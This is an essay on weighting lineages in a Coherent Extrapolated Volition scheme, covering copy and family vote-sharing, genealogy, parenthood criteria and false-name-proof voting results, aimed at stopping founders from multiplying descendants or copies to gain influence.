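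But per stirpes division can give cousins very unequal weights. If the lineage has ten units, the only child gets five, more than anyone has under equal counting. A designer could cap each person at one unit and divide the excess among the other cousins, but here that would give all ten grandchildren one unit each, the same as per capita division. If the lineage has five units, the cap would leave the only child with one unit and each of the others with 0.44, compared with 2.5 and 0.28 without it.

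Wills usually deal with people who have died, but CEV is for the living, so the rule must also cover living parents. One solution is to treat a living parent as one more heir to their own portion. If the founder and both children in the example were still alive, the founder and each child's branch would each get a third. The parent of one would split their third with that child, leaving each with a sixth. The parent of nine would split theirs ten ways, leaving each with a thirtieth. The founder would then have ten times the weight of anyone in the larger branch. Under a per capita rule, all 13 people would have equal weight.

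Per stirpes division therefore favours people near the top of the family tree, so it may suit founders. It also gives members of a large branch a reason to discourage births there, since a new sibling reduces their weight but not their cousins'. Per capita division spreads that loss over the whole lineage. If the new member agrees with the existing members, however, the existing members lose weight but no influence over the outcome, because the new member uses the lost weight as they would have.

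### Sharing a vote with one's copies

Most published proposals for limiting a lineage's influence are about copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, societies would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most duplicates. One change they mention would require people to share their voting power with their duplicates. They reason that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans who could duplicate themselves, a similar rule may be acceptable for digital minds that can do the same.

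Dearnaley gives all copies of a person a single vote between them, which amounts to one unit per lineage of copies. In *3. Uploading*, the vote belongs to the original biological individual, so an upload inherits it if uploading destroys the brain. If the brain survives, the original shares the vote with the uploads, and Dearnaley leaves open how they should split or assign it.

Once the copies in a lineage start to disagree, it matters whether they cast their shared vote as a block or split it equally. If they voted as a block, 501 copies out of 1,000 could control the whole vote and the other 499 would have no say. If each copy had a thousandth of a vote, both groups would have influence in proportion to their size. Splitting fits CEV better, because the AI extrapolates each volition separately and looks for agreement afterwards.

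Under Dearnaley's rule, the weights in the example depend on whether the lineages grew by copying or by ordinary births. If the lineages of 2, 10 and 1,000 consisted of copies of three people, each lineage would get a third of the weight. If they were families that had grown by ordinary births, the largest would get 98.8%.

A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed a rule that covers both cases. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", splits their voting power with the copy, so the total never changes. If copies start out with the opinions of the person they came from, the balance of opinion shifts only when someone changes their mind.

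Under this rule, a lineage's limit is its own size on the starting date. If the lineage of 1,000 had only ten members then, it would still have ten units now, and the result would be the same as with a hard cap of 10. If it had already reached 1,000, it would keep its 98.8%. The rule favors whichever groups grew fastest before the starting date, just as basing CEV on an earlier population would.

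The commenter did not specify how to divide a vote. If each copy received half of its maker's vote, members' weights would, oddly, depend on the order of copying. Suppose someone makes three copies one after another, giving each half of their remaining vote. The copies get a half, a quarter and an eighth of the vote, and the original keeps an eighth. If the original instead makes one copy and each of the two then makes another, all four have a quarter. The lineage has one vote in both cases. Someone who makes ten copies one at a time would keep less than a thousandth of a vote. Per capita division avoids this, but it requires taking weight back from older copies whenever anybody in the lineage makes a new one.

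Sharing a vote also makes copying risky for the original. If a copy comes to disagree, the original has lost half a vote to an opponent, so people would have a reason to make copies that cannot change their minds. Others in the discussion had already expected such pressure. When one suggested giving copies a full vote after a waiting period, to let them diverge from the original, another replied that uploads could be designed not to diverge. A waiting period would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. It would also have stopped Dr. Evil, who had only a week, but it would not stop a founder who starts making copies early.

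Another possibility is to let every copy vote and restrict copying. A participant in the same discussion objected that anyone rich enough to run copies would want to make them. They expected either a majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government would have to suppress. If copies shared a vote, the government would have no electoral reason to stop anyone from making them, though it might have other reasons.

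Votes are easier to share than most other things. Someone else in the thread suggested that a person who makes an illegal clone should lose all their legal rights to the clone, including their property. This raised the question of what would happen after 100 illegal clones. A hundredth of a person's property, or of a guaranteed minimum income, might be too little to survive on, whereas a hundredth of a vote does nobody physical harm. The objection has more force against Dearnaley, who divides one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth among the copies as well as the vote. The designers of a CEV could adopt his weighting rule without the rest of his proposal.

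Bostrom and Shulman suggest that close copies of an AI might share certain rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. We hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and several instances of one AI may resemble each other more closely than a person resembles their younger self. This argument supports giving a joint vote to recent copies more than to old ones, and hardly supports giving one to a person's children.

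### Passing weight on through two parents

Children have two parents, which complicates the commenter's rule for copies "electronic or flesh". The simplest way to conserve weight across generations is for both parents to pass on all their weight and for their children to divide it equally. If each parent starts with one unit, each of *n* children gets 2/*n* units. An only child gets two units, two children get one each, and four children get half a unit each.

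The differences multiply if the pattern continues. Suppose couples in one group always have one child, couples in another always have four, and everyone marries within their own group. Each person's weight then doubles with every generation in the first group and halves in the second.

| Generation | Weight per person, one-child couples | Weight per person, four-child couples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
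| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 64 to 1 |

A group's total weight does not change with its birth rate, which is the purpose of the rule. If each group starts with eight people, then after three generations the one-child group has a single member with eight units, and the four-child group has 64 members with an eighth of a unit each, which also makes eight.

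Marriage between groups narrows the gap. If the descendants of both groups always married outsiders with one unit, an only child in the third generation would have four units and a member of the four-child line about 0.34, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. The drawback is that the line's weight no longer depends only on its own members, since a person with many siblings could recover some weight by marrying an only child.

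It is also hard to decide when weight should pass from parents to children. If parents passed on their weight at a child's birth, most people with children would have none. If they kept it all until they died, young children would have none. As a compromise, parents and children could share the couple's two units equally while both parents are alive, so that each person has 2/(*n* + 2). Each member of a family with one child would then have two thirds of a unit, and each member of a family with four children would have one third. When the parents died, their shares would pass to the children, who would each have 2/*n* as before.

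The scheme also needs a rule for people without children. If their weight lapsed when they died, everyone else's share would rise slightly and their family would lose that weight. A couple could prevent this by having one child, but a second child would add nothing to the family's total.

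## What counts as one lineage

Capping a lineage's weight requires a list of its members. This list is easy to draw up for Dr. Evil's uploads, since they all come only from him. But a child has two parents and four grandparents, so it belongs to several families at once.

Two relatives of the same person also need not be related to each other. Ana and Ben are cousins because their mothers are sisters, and Ben and Chloe are cousins because their fathers are brothers, but Ana and Chloe share no recent ancestor. If a rule puts Ana in Ben's lineage and Ben in Chloe's, Ana and Chloe end up in the same one, along with Chloe's cousins on her mother's side and their cousins in turn, until the lineage contains nearly everybody. To keep Ana and Chloe apart, the rule has to ignore one side of Ben's family or divide Ben between two lineages.

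### How quickly family trees merge

A person has up to 2^*k* ancestors *k* generations back, or 1,024 at ten generations and about a million at 20. At 25 years per generation, the formula gives about 1.1 trillion ancestors 1,000 years ago, when Europe had some 50 million inhabitants, as *Zen and deep evolution* points out. A European's family tree must therefore contain the same people many thousands of times over, and other Europeans' trees contain those people too.

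In 1999 Joseph Chang, a statistician at Yale, calculated how many generations back family trees meet if everyone is equally likely to have children with anyone else. They meet after about log₂ *N* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. For a million people that is 20 generations, and for eight billion it is 33, or roughly a thousand years, according to Hawks, in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* At that distance at least one person is an ancestor of everybody. The identical-ancestors point is about 1.77 times as many generations back, and everyone alive before it is an ancestor either of all living people or of none. Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette, in *On the genealogy of a population of biparental individuals*, also found that any two trees in such a population soon become identical as they are traced back, and that about 80% of the ancestral population appears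 in them.

People mostly have children with someone who lives nearby, so Chang joined Douglas Rohde, a cognitive scientist, and Steve Olson, a science writer, to build models that include geography. They published the results in *Nature* in 2004. Freethought Blogs' *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006) describes two of the models. The simpler one divides 250 million people among ten regions, and neighbouring regions exchange one pair of migrants per generation. The other simulates continents, countries and towns. Each person has one chance to leave their birthplace, migrants to another continent must pass through particular ports, and birth rates follow historical estimates.

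| Model | Most recent common ancestor | Identical-ancestors point |
|---|---|---|
| Random mating (Chang) | AD 1100 | AD 400 |
| Ten regions | 300 BC | 3000 BC |
| Continents, countries and towns | AD 55 | 2000 BC |
| The same, with very cautious settings | 1415 BC | 5353 BC |

Geography delays the merging less than one might expect, because each migrant brings a whole family tree. *Your ancestors lived all over the world* (gcbias, 2017), a geneticist's blog post, traces one person's ancestors through a simulated population of a million in ten regions. Each parent has a 1-in-50 chance of coming from a neighbouring region and a 1-in-5,000 chance of coming from farther away. The person's tree reaches a neighbouring region four generations back. Eleven generations back, a couple of their roughly 2,000 ancestors come from distant regions, and the tree then spreads through those regions too. Olson,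 in *Research on Ancestry*, compares humanity to a small-world network, in which a few random links between tight clusters make the whole behave much like one cluster.

The dates are uncertain by a thousand years or more. Humphrys reports in *Common ancestors of all humans* that an earlier simulation by Rohde, from 2002, put the common ancestor at around AD 300. Using a more realistic model of how people choose partners, Rohde also found that about 60% of those who had children before the identical-ancestors point are ancestors of everyone, compared with Chang's 80% of the whole population. Little genetic evidence on migration was available in 2004. Researchers have since found South American ancestry in Polynesia and South Asian ancestry among Aboriginal Australians. Hawks thinks the models probably assume too little migration, which would make the true dates more recent.

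Tasmania is the main exception. The sea cut it off from Australia some 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anybody crossed the strait before European ships arrived in the 1600s. In an email that Zimmer (2004) reproduces in *more on common ancestors*, Olson doubted that Tasmania was completely isolated, since the crossing is only 60 miles. Peaceful Science's *How does the isolation of Tasmania impact recent universal ancestry?* treats the matter as unsettled, because it is hard to prove that there were no migrants rather than almost none.

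Tasmania's possible isolation hardly affects the date of the most recent common ancestor for a CEV, which counts only the living. After the colonists' violence and diseases, everyone alive today with Aboriginal Tasmanian ancestors also has British or other ancestors. But if Tasmania was isolated, the people who lived there in 2000 BC are ancestors of some living people but not others, so the identical-ancestors point would be before the sea rose and cut the island off.

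Either way, a founder from before that point heads a lineage of everyone or of no one, and capping it changes nobody's share. More recent founders head lineages that overlap. If everyone has two children who grow up to have two of their own, and relatives never marry, then after 20 generations, or 500 years, a founder has more than a million descendants in the youngest generation alone. A share cap of 0.01% allows a lineage about 820,000 members at full weight, so it would apply to the descendants of someone who had two children in 1500. Almost everyone alive would belong to many such lineages.

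Replacing families with larger groups wouldn't give clear boundaries either. *A geographic history of human genetic ancestry* criticises sorting people into a few fixed populations, because the categories are ill-defined and leave out most of what DNA shows about a person's ancestry.

### One line, fractions or a starting date

The simplest way to give everyone a single lineage is to trace only fathers, as surnames do in many countries, or only mothers. Each person has one father, and so belongs to only one male line. This method still needs a starting date, because these lines also merge when traced far enough back. All living people's maternal lines meet in one woman who lived 100,000 to 200,000 years ago.

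A male-line rule would miss many of the people a cap is supposed to cover. If a founder and all his descendants have 100 children each, half of them sons, his fourth generation has 100 million members, but only 12.5 million belong to his male line. Choosing only boys, as Xu Bo hoped to do, would keep all of them in the line. A woman who had 1,000 children through surrogates, each with a different sperm donor, would head no lineage, because the rule would assign her children to 1,000 male lines.

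Under fractional membership, a child belongs half to each parent's lineage and a grandchild a quarter to each grandparent's. A descendant *k* generations after a founder belongs 1/2^*k* to the founder's lineage. Each person's fractions add up to one. This solves the problem of the farmer from 1500, whose million youngest descendants each belong about a millionth to his lineage and together count as one member. A founder's total grows over the generations only if the family averages more than two children per person.

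But splitting each child between the parents' lineages weakens the cap just where it should apply. Suppose a man has 83 million children with 83 million different women. Half of each child counts towards his lineage, which gives it 41.5 million units, and a share cap of 0.01% reduces that to about 820,000. The other half counts towards the mother's lineage, which is nowhere near the cap and keeps its full weight. The children therefore have over 42 million units between them, or about 0.5% of the total, and all of them may lean towards their father's views. They would have had 1% under equal counting, so the cap has only halved their influence.

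The designers could instead count each child as a full member of both parents' lineages and apply whichever limit is stricter. The 83 million children would then share 820,000 units, as intended, but this would disadvantage the mothers' families. If a woman had one child with this man, the child's weight would drop to about 1% of a person's, even though her own family is small.

If people belong in full to several lineages, the number of lineages per person doubles with each generation traced back. Fixing a founding generation stops the doubling. Everyone alive on a chosen date heads a lineage, and people born later belong to the lineages of the founders they descend from. If the date is recent, a child has two founders, or four if its parents were also born after the date. The two-parent rule, which divides a couple's weight among their children, also needs such a date.

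Any such date favors the groups that had already multiplied by then. In the comments under the Dr. Evil story, Wei Dai asked why Dr. Evil's increase is less legitimate than the gains various groups made in earlier periods.

For example, two brothers might both be childless in 1900. One starts a family in which everyone has two children, and the other starts a family in which everyone has four. By 2000 the first has 16 great-great-grandchildren and the second has 256. If each lineage gets one unit and lineages are counted from 2000, the second family has 16 times the weight of the first in that generation. If they are counted from 1900, the two families are equal, but families that had more children in the 19th century get more weight. Earlier dates have the same problem, and before the identical-ancestors point there are no separate families left to compare.

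So a starting date cannot make up for past growth. Equal individual weight cannot either, since it takes today's population as it is, including the effects of past conquests and famines, so a recent date is no less fair in this respect. Its narrower purpose is to stop people from having children or making copies to gain influence over the AI. Nobody could have done that before hearing of the idea, and one commenter suggested starting from when CEV was introduced. With a date of 2004, all of Dr. Evil's copies made in 2045 would belong to his lineage, while gains from the 19th century would remain. Those earlier gains may be unjust, but they were not a response to the rule, and a cap is a poor way to correct them.

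The choice of date matters much less if the limit is high. At one unit per lineage, a girl born the day before the date gets a full unit, while her sister, born two days later, shares their parents' units. With a limit of 820,000 members, both sisters get a full unit. Even if the date were 1900, a lineage would reach that limit in four generations only if the founder and each descendant had about 30 children. Wei Dai's challenge is therefore serious for strict rules, which make an ordinary family's weight depend on the year chosen, but mostly doesn't affect a share cap with a high limit.

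### Who counts as a parent

A starting date sets where lineages begin but does not determine which births belong to them. People ordinarily call someone a "parent" if they decide to have a child, provide the egg or sperm, carry the pregnancy, or raise the child. One couple usually does all of this. When different people do, the child's lineage can depend on which of these roles is used to define parenthood.

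| Case | Genetic | Gestational | Social | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous donor with 500 children | One lineage | Up to 500 | Up to 500 | Up to 500 |
| Magnate who commissions 500 children from others' eggs and sperm | Many | Many | One, if the magnate raises them | One |
| Couple who adopt ten orphans | Birth families | Birth mothers | The couple | Birth families |
| One person who orders 500 clones of themselves | One | Many | One, if that person raises them | One |
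| Child with DNA from four adults | All four | Whoever carries it | Whoever raises it | Whoever arranged the birth |

Only genes connect the donor's 500 children, which makes the genetic criterion look sensible. But most of the couples would otherwise have had a child with another donor's sperm, so he changes whose genes the children carry and adds few people to the base. Because he raises none of them, his gain is probably well below the 150 perfect supporters that a match of 0.3 would give him.

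The magnate is the more dangerous case, and the genetic criterion doesn't cover it. If he buys eggs and sperm from hundreds of strangers, his children are no more related to him than to anybody else, and a DNA test would put them in hundreds of lineages. Yet none of them would exist without him, and he controls their upbringing, which is likely to shape their politics. He could stop at ten children or go on to ten thousand, and a cap should ensure that he gains no extra weight by going on.

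Counting by pregnancy rarely produces a large lineage, since one woman can carry only so many children. This makes it useful for limiting numbers. In the discussion of Wei Dai's story, one participant wanted to exclude anybody conceived with technical help from the first round, and another thought it would be enough to require that a person had grown in a human womb. But who carried a child is weak evidence of who gains from the birth. The magnate's surrogates have no influence over his children's values after the birth, and children from an artificial womb would have no gestational parent.

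The social criterion is better because the people who raise a child do shape its views, but it handles adoption badly. A couple who take in ten orphans add nobody to the extrapolation base, yet a strict cap would give them a reason not to adopt. They may gain some influence by teaching the children what they believe, but so do schoolteachers, preachers and novelists, and a CEV doesn't reduce the weight of people who read the same books. If someone paid strangers to have babies for adoption, the payment would matter more than the upbringing because it would add people to the base.

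A clone is essentially an identical twin born later. A DNA test would identify the parents of the person it was copied from as its own parents, and that person as its sibling. A rule that defines lineage by genetics would therefore need an exception to count the person who ordered the clones as their founder. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about a world of clonal clans, Gwern expects clones to be alike in intelligence and personality but to disagree a good deal about politics and religion. Clones would therefore be much less useful to a founder than Dr. Evil's uploads, which start with all his memories and opinions.

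Several adults can also share genetic parenthood. When the Oregon researchers replaced the nuclei of donated eggs, the eggs kept the donors' mitochondria. These small structures have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from the egg. A female-line test based on this DNA would assign a child from such an egg to the egg donor instead of the woman who supplied the nucleus. In vitro gametogenesis might also let two couples have a child together. A laboratory would make an embryo from each couple, grow an egg from one embryo's cells and sperm from the other's, and combine them. Each of the four adults would contribute about a quarter of the child's DNA, and the child's immediate genetic parents would be two embryos that were never born. Fractional membership can handle this case, but so can the decision criterion, since the four adults arranged the birth together.

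Asking who decided on a birth therefore tracks engineered influence better than the other criteria do. However, "decided" needs a careful definition because many people can contribute to the decision. For example, a clinic agrees to treat a couple, a grandmother urges them on, and a government offers them money. A workable definition would count as a founder anyone who sought that particular birth and could have prevented it by withholding their own money or consent. For most children, the founders are the two ordinary parents. The magnate is the founder of the children he commissions, but the surrogates and clinic staff, who provide a service at his request, are not. If nobody planned a pregnancy, the genetic parents can be the default.

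This definition misses people and institutions that encourage births without deciding on any particular one, such as a religious leader who tells a million followers to have ten children each, or a government that pays every family a child benefit. Baum's example of a long-standing policy to raise one group's birth rate would also remain outside the cap. Extending the criterion to encouragement would cover these cases, but it would also make a government the founder of every child whose parents took the benefit into account. The designers would then be capping whole nations, most of whose members had children for their own reasons.

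The commissioned children will eventually have children. If their decisions to do so start new lineages, a founder can escape the cap by waiting one generation. If the grandchildren remain in the founder's lineage, the number of founders per person again doubles with each generation, but this takes decades to matter with a recent starting date and a limit in the hundreds of thousands.

### People and minds made to one design

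A design lineage consists of beings made from one template or by one designer, whether or not they share ancestors. It is meant for cases where one person shapes many others without being anyone's parent.

Suppose a company offers an edited genome and 1,000 unrelated couples use it. If they all implant embryos with the same complete genome, the children are clones of one another and genetically unrelated to the couples who raise them. If each couple instead applies the same 200 edits to an embryo of their own, the children inherit almost all their DNA from their parents. Under the decision criterion, both cases produce 1,000 small lineages, none headed by the company, because the couples decided to have the children.

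Relatedness doesn't help much in deciding which of these is a design lineage. Geneticists measure it with the kinship coefficient, the chance that a copy of a gene picked at random from one person and a copy picked at random from another come from the same ancestor. *Composite likelihood method for inferring local pedigrees* gives 1/4 for full siblings and 1/256 for third cousins. The coefficient is 1/2 for clones and close to zero for the children with 200 shared edits. A rule requiring a minimum kinship would therefore include the clones even if the company had selected their genome for good health, and exclude the edited children even if the edits were meant to make them obedient.

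The shared part's effect on people's wishes matters more than its size. A billion people could carry a mutation that protects against malaria without it moving the extrapolated volition in anyone's favour. A disposition to defer to authority could move it a long way. Like other inherited temperaments, that disposition would also be more likely to survive extrapolation than a false belief the children learned at school.

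A reasonable test is whether one person or organisation chose, for many people, features that shape what those people would want on reflection. The 200 edits for obedience meet this test, but the malaria mutation doesn't. Unlike weighting by resemblance, the test depends only on what the designer did, however similar the children turn out to be, so strangers who happen to agree don't count as a design lineage.

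Ordinary embryo selection would almost never count. Each couple chooses among its own embryos, and known genetic variants predict little about anyone's politics. Even if a genetic score explained 1% of the differences in some political attitude, and a couple picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the child's expected position would move by only about 0.11 standard deviations, because the score is weak and siblings differ less than strangers do. If opinion is normally distributed, about 54% of such children would end up on the favoured side of the average, instead of 50%. A company that secretly ranked embryos this way for a million births would gain roughly 43,000 people on that side, in a base of 8.2 billion.

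Embryo selection would start to matter if the scores became far more accurate and one company chose the same convictions for a large share of all births. The designers could specify in advance that ranking embryos by disease risk or height never creates a design lineage, which would protect parents who only want a healthy child. Ranking embryos by the values the children are predicted to hold would create one if a single organisation set the ranking for more than a certain number of children. That limit is a matter of judgment, but it makes sense to use the same one as for other lineages.

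Digital minds raise the same question more often, if the extrapolation base includes them. Exact copies of one mind clearly belong to one lineage. Variants are harder to classify because minds can share a template but not a designer, or the reverse. Suppose a company builds and publishes a mind, and two rivals adapt it to hold opposite values. The adapted minds share a template but have different designers. If the first company then builds another mind from scratch and gives it the same values as its first, those two minds share a designer but have no common template.

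Grouping minds by template would force the rivals' minds to share a weight although they want opposite things, and would give the first company a new weight each time it started afresh. Grouping by designer works better in both cases, but the designer has to be the person who really makes the choices. When a customer orders a million variants and specifies what they should care about, the customer is the founder and the company plays much the same role as a fertility clinic. Like a child, a mind that combines two designers' work can belong to both lineages.

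The designers of a CEV can ask, for both people and digital minds, who decided that they would exist and who decided what they would value. Whoever makes either decision can use it to engineer influence. Most people alive today exist because their parents decided they would, but nobody decided what they would value.

### What the evidence can establish

Genetic parenthood is the easiest criterion to check. Laboratories can identify a parent or sibling with near certainty, and they don't need samples from the whole family. The tests in *Composite likelihood method for inferring local pedigrees* included a simulated family of 45 over five generations, with DNA from only ten members. *py_ped_sim* describes how investigators identify suspects and human remains by finding genetic relatives and building a family tree around them. A donor's 500 children would show up as a large cluster of half-siblings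 even without his DNA. Laboratories could trace male lines using only the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons, and female lines using only mitochondrial DNA.

DNA becomes less useful for assigning people to a lineage the further back its founder lived. Fifth cousins sometimes share no DNA from their common ancestors, and *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* (2008) shows that the most recent common ancestor of a population need not have any genetic relation to the people alive today. DNA tests could therefore assign people to founders who were alive in 2004, but not to founders who were alive in 1500.

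The designers also cannot treat just any shared stretch of DNA as proof of a common lineage. In *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe*, Ralph and Coop (2013) looked for long shared segments in 2,257 Europeans, excluding close relatives, and found an average of 831 per person. Most pairs that shared any segments shared only one. Ralph and Coop concluded that even people from distant parts of Europe have common ancestors within the past 1,000 years. A test that grouped people by such segments would join most of the continent into one family, as happened with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

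Cheap tests would show that clones belong to the same lineage but, as Gwern notes, could not tell them apart. A registry would need fingerprints or very thorough sequencing to be sure it had counted 500 people rather than one person 500 times.

Pregnancy and upbringing leave hardly any genetic trace, so those criteria depend on records. In many countries, birth records name the woman who gave birth, though some courts put the commissioning parents on the certificate instead. For upbringing, a registry would need adoption files and custody orders, and would have to update them when a child changed homes.

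The decision criterion requires the most varied evidence: surrogacy contracts, payments to agencies, clinics' consent forms and petitions for parental rights like the one Xu filed in Los Angeles. These records are often private and spread over several countries. DNA tests can help by revealing an unusual number of half-siblings, after which someone can look for the contracts. But they don't detect a magnate who uses a different donor for every child. In that case, leaving aside deliberate misreporting, the best sign would be payments from one account to many agencies.

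For design lineages, a laboratory could find identical rare edits in unrelated children, but it would need the records of the company that made the edits to learn what they were for. Copies of a digital mind are easy to recognise from their files, but recognising variants would require a history of their training and modification, including who paid for the work and what instructions they gave.

With a limit of several hundred thousand members, a registry could leave out almost every family, and officials could investigate only the few people or companies responsible for thousands of births or copies. The AI might do much of the remaining work, since a system that can extrapolate billions of volitions could probably also work out who commissioned a child. But a founder who expected the AI to miss the connection would still have a reason to create the children, and the children would already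 exist by the time the AI discovered the connection.

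## Splitting a lineage to evade the cap, and weighting by resemblance instead

A founder who can hide the connection between two groups of descendants gets two caps' worth of weight instead of one. Changing the formula doesn't solve this, because any formula that never rewards splitting also fails to cap a lineage's weight.

### Why every cap rewards splitting

Let *f*(*n*) again be the total weight of a lineage with *n* members. Splitting a lineage in two never pays if, for all sizes *a* and *b*,

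*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*a* + *b*).

Taking two groups of *n* members gives *f*(2*n*) ≥ 2*f*(*n*). Adding a third group gives *f*(3*n*) ≥ *f*(2*n*) + *f*(*n*) ≥ 3*f*(*n*), and in general *f*(*kn*) ≥ *k* × *f*(*n*) for every whole number *k*. If a cap keeps every lineage's weight at or below *C*, then *k* × *f*(*n*) ≤ *C*, so *f*(*n*) ≤ *C* ÷ *k*. Since *k* can be as large as we like, *f*(*n*) has to be zero.

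So under any cap that gives people some weight, lineages of some size must gain weight by splitting. Under a hard cap of 10, a lineage of 1,000 has 10 units, but if it splits into 100 lineages of 10, they have 1,000 units in total. Against the lineages of 2 and 10 in the earlier example, splitting raises its share from 45.5% to 98.8%, the same as under equal counting.

Splitting need not benefit lineages of every size, however. Under the hard cap, a family of ten gains nothing by posing as two families of five, because all its members already count in full. A high hard cap therefore gives ordinary families no reason to misreport who their relatives are. Under the saturating cap, the same family would gain by splitting, since two lineages of five together have 7.1 units and one lineage of ten has 5.3.

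A designer might also want merging never to increase lineages' combined weight, which requires *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≥ *f*(*a* + *b*). Both conditions hold only if the two sides are always equal, which means *f*(*n*) = *n* × *f*(1) and everyone counts equally. Weighting each lineage by the square of its size would remove any gain from splitting, but two lineages of ten could raise their combined weight from 200 to 400 by merging, and everyone would have a reason to join the largest lineage.

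This proof assumes that a lineage's weight depends only on its own size, which is not true under a share cap. But splitting a lineage still increases its total weight there. With a share cap of 0.01%, Dr. Evil would need about 9,920 lineages to get back the 99.2% that equal counting would give his trillion copies.

### What the work on false identities proves

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves a more general result about Bitcoin, in which computers known as miners compete to solve a puzzle and the winner earns a reward. The paper considers rules that set each miner's expected reward according to everyone's computing power. Paying miners in proportion to their computing power is the only such rule that ignores miners' names, pays out the whole reward, never lets a miner gain by splitting into several accounts, and never lets all the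 members of a group gain by pooling their power and sharing the proceeds in proportion.

To see why, suppose there are *m* miners with one unit of power each. Because the rule ignores names, each must get 1/*m* of the reward. Now replace *h* of them with one miner who has *h* units. If the rule paid this large miner more than *h*/*m*, the small miners would have gained by pooling, and if it paid less, the large miner would gain by splitting. So the large miner must get exactly *h*/*m*, and repeating the argument for further large miners covers every other case.

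The theorem also covers share caps if lineages replace miners and members replace computing power. A share cap does not depend on the lineages' names, distributes all the weight and never rewards merging, so it has to reward splitting.

The comparison fails when a lineage grows. Chen and colleagues ask what miners can gain by rearranging the computing power they already have. A miner who buys more machines earns more, as Bitcoin's designers intended. The designers of a lineage cap want to prevent a lineage from gaining weight by adding copies, but the only rule that is safe against regrouping gives full weight to every new copy of Dr. Evil.

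The theorem also assumes that miners care only about their average reward. If they dislike risk and the whole reward goes to one miner at random, no rule that pays anything passes all the tests, because pooling makes income steadier. Dividing the reward instead of the chance of winning it removes this problem. This is also a reason against a random-dictator fallback in CEV, which would give cautious groups a reason to agree on a joint programme in advance.

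In research on voting, a rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting under additional identities. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) explain in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that majority rule fails this test. If one person prefers A and two prefer B, A's supporter can win by inventing two more voters. With two options, the best false-name-proof rule chooses an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flips a coin. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, A wins only half the time.

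More options make matters worse. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer considered rules that treat all options alike and never reward anyone for not voting. Any such rule that is false-name-proof must pick an option at random, draw two at random and apply the unanimity test to that pair, or mix the two methods.

Unlike an election, CEV allows the AI to take no action when people disagree. If the AI acted only on unanimous wishes, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would have no more power than Dr. Evil alone. But then any one person, including him, could block everything.

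A better rule is possible if false identities cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) assumes that each extra vote costs *c*, a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have votes, the best rule makes the leading option win with probability ½ plus *c* times its lead in votes, up to a maximum of 1. A voter then never gains more from an extra vote than it costs. With *c* = 0.15, an option that leads by five votes to two wins 95% of the time.

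In a large electorate, even a cost that is tiny relative to the value of winning is enough. Suppose a founder would pay $10 billion to win, and each false identity costs $100,000. Then *c* is 0.00001, and a lead of 50,000 votes guarantees victory. Few contests among billions of people would be closer than that.

The result depends on each cheat paying alone. When supporters can share the cost, the best rule gives the option leading five to two only a 66% chance. In the example with *c* = 0.00001, a lead of a billion votes to one would raise an option's chance from 50% to only 50.02%. Making false identities expensive would therefore do much more to stop a lone tycoon than to stop a movement with a million donors.

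These models also assume that the extra voters don't exist, so checking identities exposes the fraud. But a founder's commissioned children are real people who would pass any identity check, because the founder hides only who arranged their births.

Some of the less demanding checks that Conitzer and Yokoo describe could still be useful. One relies on the fact that a cheat can easily link fake accounts to one another on a social network but will struggle to get strangers to link to them. The organiser can therefore reject any cluster of accounts that connects to trusted accounts through only one or two people. Dr. Evil's archived copies would fail this test because nobody else knows them. However, the test would admit commissioned children who have school friends, and it would reject the isolated tribes that CEV deliberately includes.

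Another approach is to verify only the votes that could decide the outcome. If A is ahead and B has n votes, the organiser asks n + 1 of A's voters for identification, discards the votes of those who don't respond, and counts again. The AI could similarly investigate only the lineages whose merger would change the outcome.

### Front founders, mixed gametes and hidden parents

The simplest way to split a lineage is to recruit nominal founders. The decision criterion depends on who arranged a birth, so a magnate could give money to 100 people and have each of them sign the contracts for some of the births.

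Buying 1% of the weight through births would cost over $16 trillion at today's prices. A share cap of 0.01% would add little to that, since the buyer would need only about 100 fronts to hold the weight. If births or copies become cheap enough for someone to attempt this, the cap will protect everyone else only if somebody discovers the fronts.

With a lower cap, the magnate needs more fronts, any of whom might inform the authorities. If each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that a hundred fronts all keep quiet is about 37%. With a cap of 0.0001%, the magnate would need 10,000 fronts, and at least one would almost certainly inform. That favours a low cap, despite its effect on large clans.

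A group can evade the cap by mixing gametes, because every child has two parents. A hundred men and a hundred women who share a cause can form 10,000 different couples. If each couple headed a separate lineage, these 200 people could hold all of the weight despite a cap of 0.01% per lineage. Under fractional membership, where a child belongs half to each parent's lineage, they head only 200 lineages and can hold at most 2%. Lineages should therefore belong to individuals, not couples. This still wouldn't stop a founder who buys all the eggs and sperm from strangers.

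Founders can also conceal parentage through private donations, false documents or clinics in several countries. For digital minds, they could use shell companies. If the AI later discovers the connection, it can merge the lineages and apply one cap. But this leaves the founder with as much weight as an honest founder with the same number of descendants. The founder loses only the money and effort spent on the attempt, so the risk of discovery is a weak deterrent unless it carries a further penalty.

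The opposite fraud is also possible. Merging lineages reduces their weight if together they exceed the cap, so their rivals would have a reason to forge evidence that two unrelated founders were colluding. A registry that readily accepted such accusations would catch more fronts, but it would also take weight away from innocent people.

### How shareholders got round voting caps

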